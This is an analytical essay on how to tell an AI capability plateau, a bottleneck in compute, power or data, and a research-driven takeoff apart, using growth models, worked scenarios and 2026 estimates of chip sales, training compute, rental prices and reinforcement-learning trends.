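# Telling an AI capability plateau, a bottleneck and a takeoff apart from early signals

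## What plateau, bottleneck and takeoff mean, and what each predicts

AI improves mainly because developers train models with more computing power and researchers find methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. Both computing power and the efficiency of these methods have grown roughly exponentially for more than a decade. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, mostly produced babble. By 2026, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), an AI system could translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

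People who follow AI disagree about whether progress will level off (a plateau), stall for lack of one input such as chips or electric power (a bottleneck), or speed up because AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems (a takeoff). A government would have years to write its rules in a plateau but may have months in a takeoff.

A plateau, a bottleneck and a takeoff can all begin with the same run of rising scores, and even a sudden steepening is weak evidence for any of them. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, attributes many steep curves to laboratories concentrating on a test once they notice that it is within reach of current techniques. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) argues that money and people can produce very fast growth without any self-amplification, while a process that has begun to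 amplify itself can at first be too slow to stand out from ordinary progress. Telling the three apart therefore requires some idea of what drives the capability curve, in addition to the curve itself.

### The steady trend and three departures from it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute produces, compared with an earlier date. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, put the yearly growth factors at about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. Together, these multiply effective compute by about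 11 each year, which they round down to 10.

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers usually use two proxies for it. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

The null hypothesis is a steady trend, in which capability keeps rising at its previous rate. A steady rate can still be fast, since tenfold growth a year compounds to a factor of ten billion in a decade. The trend can also stay steady while AI contributes to the research, if that help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

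In a plateau, laboratories keep adding chips and staff at the old rate, but each addition improves capability less than the same addition did before.

A bottleneck can also flatten scores, because one input has become scarce while the others keep growing. Progress resumes when somebody relieves the shortage, which can take years. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four to five.

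In a takeoff, the growth rate rises, and keeps rising, because the output of AI systems feeds back into AI research. This definition is stricter than some uses of "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers apply the phrase to any feedback from models to their successors, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the phrase and ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning capability growth that speeds up even if nobody adds people or chips. Full automation of research does not guarantee such acceleration, because each improvement may make the next one so much harder to find that growth doesn't speed up. For the same reason, machines able to design better machines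 might not bring an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would.

### A small model that produces all three

Two equations are enough to make this precise. Write E for effective compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute:

E = A × C

Efficiency then grows at a yearly rate g that depends on research:

g = θ (L^α K^(1−α))^λ A^(−β)

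The symbols mean the following.

- L is research labour, human or artificial. K is R&D compute, the computing capacity that a laboratory spends on experiments and not on the training run of a released model.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour in research. At α = 0.7, ten per cent more labour adds about seven per cent to research effort, and ten per cent more compute adds about three.
- λ, at most 1, is the penalty for working in parallel. Twice the effort at the same moment yields less than twice the progress if teams duplicate one another. At λ = 1 there is no penalty.
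- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once efficiency has risen fourfold, the same effort yields half the growth.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

The equation is based on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the same form with different symbols.

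Suppose first that humans do the research and that L and K grow at constant rates. Growth in efficiency then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, where the extra effort just makes up for ideas getting harder to find. This is the steady trend, and g would drift down from it if the numbers of people and chips both stopped growing.

Now let AI systems supply the labour. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Hold K fixed, put A in the place of L, and collect the powers of A:

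g is proportional to A^(αλ − β)

The sign of that exponent determines whether growth accelerates. If αλ exceeds β, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, which brings the next gain sooner. If αλ is smaller than β, growth fades, even though machines do all the work and their number keeps rising. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential. Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency in finite time. No physical process does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before then, though nobody knows where the bend would come.

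Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to show when progress fizzles and when it accelerates. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, later doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

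Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sums up the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the notation used here, r is λ/β if research needs no compute and αλ/β if it does. Burtsev derives essentially the same ratio from stability theory and treats it like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If the ratio is above one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models, and if it is below one, the effect dies out.

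### When labour cannot stand in for compute

The product L^α K^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form, rests on the strong assumption that with enough labour, research effort can grow without limit on a fixed stock of chips. Many machine-learning researchers would object that research requires experiments, which need chips.

A more general form lets the two inputs be poor substitutes:

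F = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is research effort and replaces L^α K^(1−α) in the growth equation. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas again. When ρ is negative, F cannot rise above K × (1−α)^(1/ρ), however large L becomes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for equal weights and no parallel penalty, as a multiple of today's pace of software progress. An unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could at most double the pace at ρ = −1, quadruple it at −0.5, multiply it by 32 at −0.2, and multiply it by 1,024 at −0.1.

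In the model, a bottleneck like this can appear in the middle of what looked like a takeoff. Labour increases sharply and g jumps. Then effort reaches its ceiling while A^(−β) keeps shrinking, so growth slows until K grows again. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute is fixed and labour is a poor substitute for it, growth could keep accelerating only if ideas got *easier* to find as the field advanced (a negative β). They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then already have set off an explosion.

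So a lot depends on ρ, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Economists usually report substitutability as σ = 1/(1−ρ), where values above 1 mean good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they counted experiments of near-frontier size instead of raw compute, they got about zero, which means perfect complements. The same spending trend produced both results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Both estimates are weak evidence, since the data cover only 27 company-years and the calculation assumes, for lack of better information, that every laboratory spends a third as much compute on research as on training.

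Besides compute, Cunningham and colleagues list data and human judgement as inputs that could be scarce. Judgement matters if AI agents can do some parts of research but not others. In Jones (2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. If AI does half of a project's work instantly and people must then do the other half at the old speed, the project takes half as long as before, however good the AI becomes.

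Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit that the equation above leaves out. With constant λ, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In practice, some experiments must wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers are useful only if somebody can divide the work and combine the results. If coordination tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, this limit changes nothing. If they lag somewhat, an explosion comes more slowly. If they lag badly, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep it rising.

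### Three paths with the same first two years

A worked example shows how little can be learned from the early data. It sets λ = 1, α = 0.7 and β = 0.5. Labour and R&D compute each grow by a factor of 1.73 a year, which triples algorithmic efficiency every year, and training compute grows fourfold a year. Effective compute therefore grows twelvefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI, used here to measure capability, rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, so the steady trend is about 16 points a year. These are round, illustrative numbers, chosen so that a takeoff is possible.

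At the end of year 2 the paths part.

On the plateau path, inputs keep growing as before, but ideas become harder to find (β jumps from 0.5 to 2) and the same multiplication of effective compute adds half as many points. Both changes are needed for a real levelling-off. Because training compute still grows fourfold a year, harder ideas alone would at first lower the yearly gain only from 16 points to about 13.

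On the bottleneck path, training compute and R&D compute both stop growing for two years, and labour can't make up for the missing experiments. In year 5 new data centres open and compute resumes its old growth rate.

On the takeoff path, AI systems take over research labour, so that L grows in step with A. Compute grows as before.

| Path | Years 1 and 2, each | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
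| Steady trend | 16 points (×3.0) | 16 (×3.0) | 16 (×3.0) | 16 (×3.0) |
| Plateau | 16 points (×3.0) | 7 (×2.0) | 6 (×1.5) | 6 (×1.4) |
| Bottleneck | 16 points (×3.0) | 6 (×2.4) | 4 (×1.8) | 13 (×1.8) |
| Takeoff | 16 points (×3.0) | 18 (×3.9) | 24 (×10) | 47 (×365) |

*ECI points gained in the year, with the growth of algorithmic efficiency in brackets.*

In year 3, the plateau and bottleneck scores differ by only one point. Both look like a slowdown from scores alone, although training compute has quadrupled in one case and stayed flat in the other. The takeoff is less than two points above the old trend in its first year and pulls clearly ahead only in its second. By year 5 the numbers are implausible, which shows the risk of extending such a model far beyond its starting point.

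The first two years also provide no information about ρ, because as long as labour and compute grow in step, research effort is the same whether they are good or poor substitutes. A long, regular history is therefore less helpful than it seems. The difference appears only when one input grows faster than the other, as happens when AI begins to supply the labour.

The example makes the takeoff too fast because it assumes that a better algorithm helps research at once. In reality, developers must first train and release a successor model. Burtsev shows that this delay limits the speed of amplification, however much money and effort go in. With the ratio αλ/β at 1.4, as in the example, and a six-month development cycle, a small lead over the old trend can double at most about once a year.

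### What each regime predicts

The model and the definitions together give a set of expectations for each indicator.

| Indicator | Steady trend | Plateau | Bottleneck | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of training and R&D compute | At the old rate | At the old rate, until investors lose patience | Slows if compute is the scarce input; otherwise unchanged | The old rate is enough; may rise later as revenue grows |
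| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Constant | Falls although effort still grows | Falls during the shortage, then recovers | Rises, and goes on rising |
| Capability slope | Constant | Falls and stays down | Falls, then recovers on relief | Steepens repeatedly |
| AI's share of research | May rise, just offsetting harder ideas | May rise with little to show for it | Rises, while finished work queues for the scarce input | Rises, and the pace of progress rises with it |
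| Price of the scarce input | No break from its past course | Eases as buyers see poorer returns | Climbs relative to other inputs | Climbs for compute, since each chip now supports more research |

No single row is decisive. A high share of AI in research fits every column, so news that AI writes most of a laboratory's code does not by itself point to a takeoff. A lasting plateau will eventually scare off investors and slow compute growth, after which the compute and capability curves will look like those of a bottleneck. Chip prices distinguish the two, because they fall when buyers have lost interest and rise when demand exceeds supply. They do not separate a bottleneck from a takeoff, since both make compute more valuable. The growth of efficiency is the better guide to that distinction.

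A related clue is how a laboratory divides its research budget. If AI makes labour abundant, the share spent on compute should climb towards 100% when labour and compute are poor substitutes, but not when they are good ones.

### Two patterns that imitate a takeoff

Some accelerations are real but don't start a takeoff. Two kinds are worth naming because, in its first year, either can look more convincing than a real takeoff.

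One is the one-time jump. Suppose that compute matters more in research than in the example above, so that α is one third and αλ is below β, which makes a takeoff on fixed compute impossible. A laboratory brings in AI agents that amount to ten times its former research labour, after which labour and compute go on growing at their old rates. Efficiency, which used to triple every year, grows 6.6-fold in the first year, 4.2-fold in the second and 3.6-fold in the third. Growth eventually returns to threefold a year, but efficiency ends up permanently about 4.6 times higher than it would have been on the old path. In the first year, efficiency grows faster than in the true takeoff in the table, where it grows 3.9-fold.

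There are good reasons to expect such jumps. Trammell thinks the shift from human to machine research could bring a large one, because AI agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard, starting from the widespread observation that autonomous agents have so far taken the low-hanging fruit. We can't infer much about the robot's later speed from how quickly it clears the lower branches.

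The other pattern is a temporary speed-up from a method that starts from a low base. For example, a new training technique might start with 0.1 per cent of a laboratory's compute. If it works and the laboratory multiplies its share by ten every six months, it will be using all the compute after eighteen months, and from then on its compute can grow only as fast as the total. Capability may well rise faster than the old trend while the share is growing, but anyone who knows the shares can work out when that extra boost will end. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at one per cent or less, since it cannot exceed the whole, and it can grow another hundredfold only if it is still that small.

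Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and attribute them to uneven progress. If a training process has two necessary steps of equal cost, and AI reduces the cost of one to zero, the total cost halves and stays there until something improves the other step. Low ceilings on improvement have the same effect. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

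In both patterns, the growth rate rises once and then falls back, whereas in a takeoff it would rise again. This difference takes time to appear, and it is not perfectly sharp, because a true takeoff can end too. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a field nears the limits of its current methods, and a self-amplifying phase can shut itself off.

### Why forecasters disagree about a software-driven takeoff

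The sharpest disagreement is over takeoff on existing hardware. Software can improve without the years needed to multiply chips, so a feedback loop through software alone would leave the least time to react. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares this loop with loops through chip design and chip production. The main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months needed to train a new model, while chip design loops take many months and chip production loops take years. The paper's very rough odds that each loop would accelerate on its own, leaving aside regulation and conflict, are 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip design and 80 per cent for chip production.

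The case for a software-driven takeoff starts with the number of AI researchers. Forethought points out that the compute used to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. Once those copies can do all of AI research, the doubling time of software might fall from about six months to one or two. Whether it keeps falling depends on r, which Forethought estimates from historical data. For image recognition, where the data are best, Epoch AI's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, for linear programming 1.1, and for learning to play games from limited data 1.6. Forethought adds an allowance for gains that these figures miss, such as improvements made after the main training run, and arrives at 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains all came while compute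 was growing.

That final range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and they predict very different growth. If the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days at r = 0.7, which still makes software about thirty times better within a year. At r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Much of the sceptics' case concerns α, the weight of labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share of research at about two thirds. In the model above, that makes α one third and cuts the relevant return to roughly a third of its value, which is below one. A stronger argument is that labour and compute are poor substitutes. Economists have estimated σ at about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, it would cap software progress at about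 six times its present pace.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that compute is a tight bottleneck. Estimates from factories measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied perhaps twofold, while a takeoff would change it by orders of magnitude. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that those do not come to need less compute. But the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress, which is hard to reconcile with a tight bottleneck. Forethought still grants that compute may limit progress after a few orders of magnitude. It puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold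 rise in effective compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

The time needed to train each new model looks like a weaker obstacle. A laboratory that finds a thirtyfold efficiency gain can use part of it to make training runs three times shorter and the rest to train models that are effectively ten times larger. Training time would therefore probably delay a takeoff without preventing it.

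A more troubling objection comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which suggests that much of the measured improvement in efficiency came from better data and from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. On fixed hardware, even excellent new algorithms would then soon stop helping. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because the industry was scaling up, and they might find others if the supply of new chips stopped. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson sees the main question as whether advances found on small models carry over to large ones, which laboratories could test.

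A takeoff could still happen if the software loop failed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Economic loops are slower and depend on construction sites and power grids, where outsiders can at least see delays.

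Cunningham and colleagues have tried to reduce the dispute to a number they can track. They set the return to research effort at one, because efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. Combined with the 6.5-point slope of the ECI, this implies that acceleration sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since early 2025, based on Anthropic engineers' own estimates of their speed-up, which are probably too high. That is below the threshold, but it is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the gain from the latest models may already be higher. Two of the researchers, summarising the work for METR, list ways an acceleration could fade. They find the evidence for none of them overwhelming, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

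## Compute, power and data as signals

With a good measure of compute, observers could tell a plateau from a bottleneck long before they could from benchmark scores. AI companies publish little about their compute, so outsiders estimate it from sales figures, electricity use and building sites.

### How outsiders count chips and training runs

Analysts estimate chip counts from revenue. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, they take the revenue that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports for AI computing, split it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divide each part by an estimated average price. The price is the least certain step. Estimates for the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, range from $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. The counts can be checked against later figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who disclosed that by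 October 2025 the company had shipped, excluding China, four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next one, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 per cent too high for the older chips and 15 per cent too low for the newer ones.

Other makers disclose less, and most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90 per cent intervals that span a factor of about two. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, which compare chips by peak 8-bit operations per second and ignore memory and communication between chips. Delivered chips take time to install. Buyers had received about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

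Electric power is the best clue to how much computing capacity a single laboratory has. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, analysts divide each year's added megawatts among chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales, weighted by each model's power draw. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind's interval is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

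These errors matter less for growth rates than for levels. An estimate that is always 30 per cent too low still gets the growth rate right. Errors that change over time are more dangerous because they distort the growth rate. If average chip prices rose by a fifth and analysts missed it, they would overcount new chips by a fifth and might wrongly report a boom.

To estimate training compute, analysts multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used (utilisation), and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for the main part of training, which would put the same run between 1.2 and 2.7 × 10^26. The largest known run by mid-2026,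 for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Few figures have been available for closed frontier models since early 2025, so evidence for the training-compute trend is weakest in the period when a change of regime would matter most.

### Growth rates in late 2026

Most of the current figures come from Epoch AI, whose dashboard, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), had its latest update in November.

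| Quantity | Latest growth | Earlier growth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5× a year | Same rate since 2020 |
| AI computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 | About 6× in 2023 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6× in the latest year | About 3.3× a year since 2022 |
| Largest single data centre | Doubles every 7 months | Series starts in August 2024 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | About 1.7× a year | Similar in 2025 |
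| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× a year since 2023 | Gains come in spurts |

*Estimates by Epoch AI, most of them from May to November 2026.*

Growth in training compute shows no break in trend. The 90 per cent interval for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate of 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. Chip sales, however, clearly slowed after the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

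The figures are roughly consistent, because spending that grows 1.7-fold a year on chips that improve 1.5-fold per dollar each year buys about 2.5 times as much computing power each year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock, which Epoch AI had put at 3.3-fold a year, must eventually settle near 2.5-fold. A slowdown in the growth of total capacity during 2026 is therefore mostly the delayed effect of a change in sales two years earlier, and weak evidence of a new bottleneck.

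OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. They can grow this fast because they started with a small share of the world's chips, about 15 to 20 per cent between them at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the two together hold 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production, and fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its AI capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1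 trillion in 2027. Longer training runs can't make up the difference indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that they have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Money could run short sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the big cloud companies' spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion in the quarter before. That is an annual growth rate of about 52 per cent, below the 70 per cent trend, although one quarter is very little evidence.

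The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projects nothing much bigger until the second half of 2027, when sites more than twice that size are expected to open and bring growth back to trend. If the largest site's capacity stayed flat in early 2027, that would therefore do little to help distinguish a plateau, a bottleneck and a takeoff.

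### A shortage or a choice to spend less

Compute growth may slow because buyers can't get more chips or because they no longer want them. Prices, especially rents for old chips, are the best way to tell which. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that rents for the H100, which first shipped in 2022, had risen by 40 per cent, even though the arrival of better chips should have lowered them. Rents for Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, a summary of news reports. CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, raised its prices by 20 per cent and its minimum contract from one year to three, a sign that customers had few alternatives.

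OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at the time that the company was not pursuing some projects because it lacked compute. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even this would not meet demand. Unmet demand despite record spending points to a supply limit. By autumn, the shortage may have stopped getting worse. Akash Network, which rents out chips, put the median H100 rate at $3.38 an hour in August, and *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), last updated in November, cited almost the same figure.

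Shortages of key parts have raised the price of AI hardware. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked close to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified HBM and packaging, not the processors themselves, as the limits on chip production in 2025. Memory was still scarce in 2026. According to Akash Network, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise 13 to 18 per cent in the third quarter and keep rising through the second half of 2027. News outlets also reported price increases of 15 to 17 per cent for Nvidia systems due in early 2027. The packaging shortage may have eased, at least for some buyers. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 per cent more than in the second. That increase almost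 certainly required much more packaging capacity, either newly built or diverted from other customers.

Signals about power are harder to interpret. Queues for grid connections can mislead because a developer may apply in several places for one project. A better sign is the gap between chips sold and chips running, since a shortage of transformers or grid connections would leave finished chips in storage. In 2025, CoreWeave's delay between receiving hardware and earning money from it fell from about three months to a few weeks, which is evidence against such a shortage at the time. But because large sites take years to build, shortages of power equipment in 2026 might not delay openings until 2027 or 2028.

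A choice to spend less would instead show up as falling rents, shorter contracts and cancelled orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that investors could withdraw if revenue disappoints, because a frontier training run already costs about $500 million and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. The 2026 spending figures show no sign of a pullback yet.

A company can still choose to use less compute for one model. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) to continue the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that GPT-5 fell short of this after the large GPT-4.5 had disappointed. Anyone who tracked only OpenAI's pretraining runs would have seen a stall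 in 2025, even though the company's total compute roughly quadrupled that year.

### Experiments, training runs and customers

Total compute can also keep growing while the share spent on research shrinks. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Training compute is therefore a poor proxy for research compute, and a laboratory could shift compute between the two for years without changing its chip purchases.

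Serving users competes with R&D for a laboratory's compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If a laboratory quadruples its compute while R&D falls from two thirds of the total to half, its research compute only triples. Laboratories are under strong pressure to shift compute towards users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Both figures are rough, and the estimates of capacity range from 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second depending on the length of users' requests. Coding agents used inside the laboratory also compete for compute. Another of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of their use by OpenAI's researchers has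 recently doubled about every month.

A bottleneck in research compute could therefore begin without a slowdown in chip sales. The warning signs would be a falling share of compute for R&D and cancelled experiments, but this information is usually private.

### Data as a separate limit

More chips help only if there is something useful to train models on. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Tasks are easiest to make when a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. AI systems can write such tasks in bulk because checking an answer is easier than finding it. In most other fields, experts have to build the tasks and decide what counts as success.

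Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL tasks for several frontier companies. He says a shortage of experts limits this work. His tasks for training models to resist malicious instructions need specialists in attacking AI systems, and he says that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

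If data were the binding limit, progress should slow first where programs can't check the answers. Some evidence fits this, since the acceleration Epoch AI found in recent years is mainly in mathematics and programming. But laboratories also concentrate on programming because it sells, so the pattern doesn't prove a shortage elsewhere. A data shortage should also raise experts' fees and the share of budgets spent on data.

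A third sign is that extra compute on the same data brings smaller and smaller gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) contains a small example. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, and the gain in time horizon from extra compute levelled off somewhat at the top. When the researchers corrected for the imbalance between model size and data, the relationship between compute and time horizon became straighter. A levelling-off that disappears after this correction suggests a lack of data rather than a general failure of scaling.

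High chip prices are evidence against data being the main limit on AI progress in 2026. If laboratories lacked good training data, extra chips would be less useful to their research teams. The argument is incomplete because much of the demand for chips comes from serving customers, but a company that drops projects for lack of compute presumably has models it could train or run with more.

There is more disagreement about a takeoff. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and he expects AI researchers to find a way to achieve it quickly. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, replies that research depends on experience nobody has recorded, such as how to choose experiments or run a huge cluster, and that collecting it would take months or years. Recent progress on tasks with checkable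 answers doesn't settle the disagreement, because both men expect such progress.

### Whether the boost from reinforcement learning ran out

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which later data can test. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months until 2024, and about every three and a half months since. The essay's favoured explanation was that laboratories were scaling up RL from a tiny share of their compute, which would make the speed-up temporary, as described earlier. It sketched a scenario in which progress begins to slow in 2026 and returns to seven-month doublings in 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend.

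Some early evidence supported this. One reader noticed that the horizon for 80 per cent success had jumped during the first wave of RL, and that its growth had returned to the earlier rate after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The horizon for 50 per cent success showed no clear slowdown, though some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated recent estimates.

By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not appeared in the ECI. On its dashboard, Epoch AI describes the index's rise since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without RL-trained reasoning. If the frontier had fallen back to 6 points a year in January 2026, it would now be nearly 7 points below the line, a noticeable gap equal to about half a year of progress. If the slowdown had begun only in July, the gap would be less than 3 points, which noise could easily obscure.

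The later data count against an early, sharp slowdown, but not against the whole argument. The forecast was about time horizons, which the ECI doesn't measure, although both sped up at about the same time in 2024. The return to the old pace was also not expected to be complete until 2027. And RL may have slowed as predicted while other factors compensated, such as larger pretraining runs or AI help with research. Figures for RL's share of training compute would distinguish these explanations, but laboratories rarely publish them.

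### How slower compute growth would reach capability

Whitfill and colleagues have made the most detailed estimate of what a compute slowdown would do. They start from the growth model described earlier, but assume that research depends on experimental compute alone. In the long run,

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of K)

where C and K stand for training and experimental compute, as before, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by one per cent. They estimate γ at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. If C and K grow together, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Adding human researchers, whose number keeps growing, reduces the effect only slightly, to a fall of about 45 per cent.

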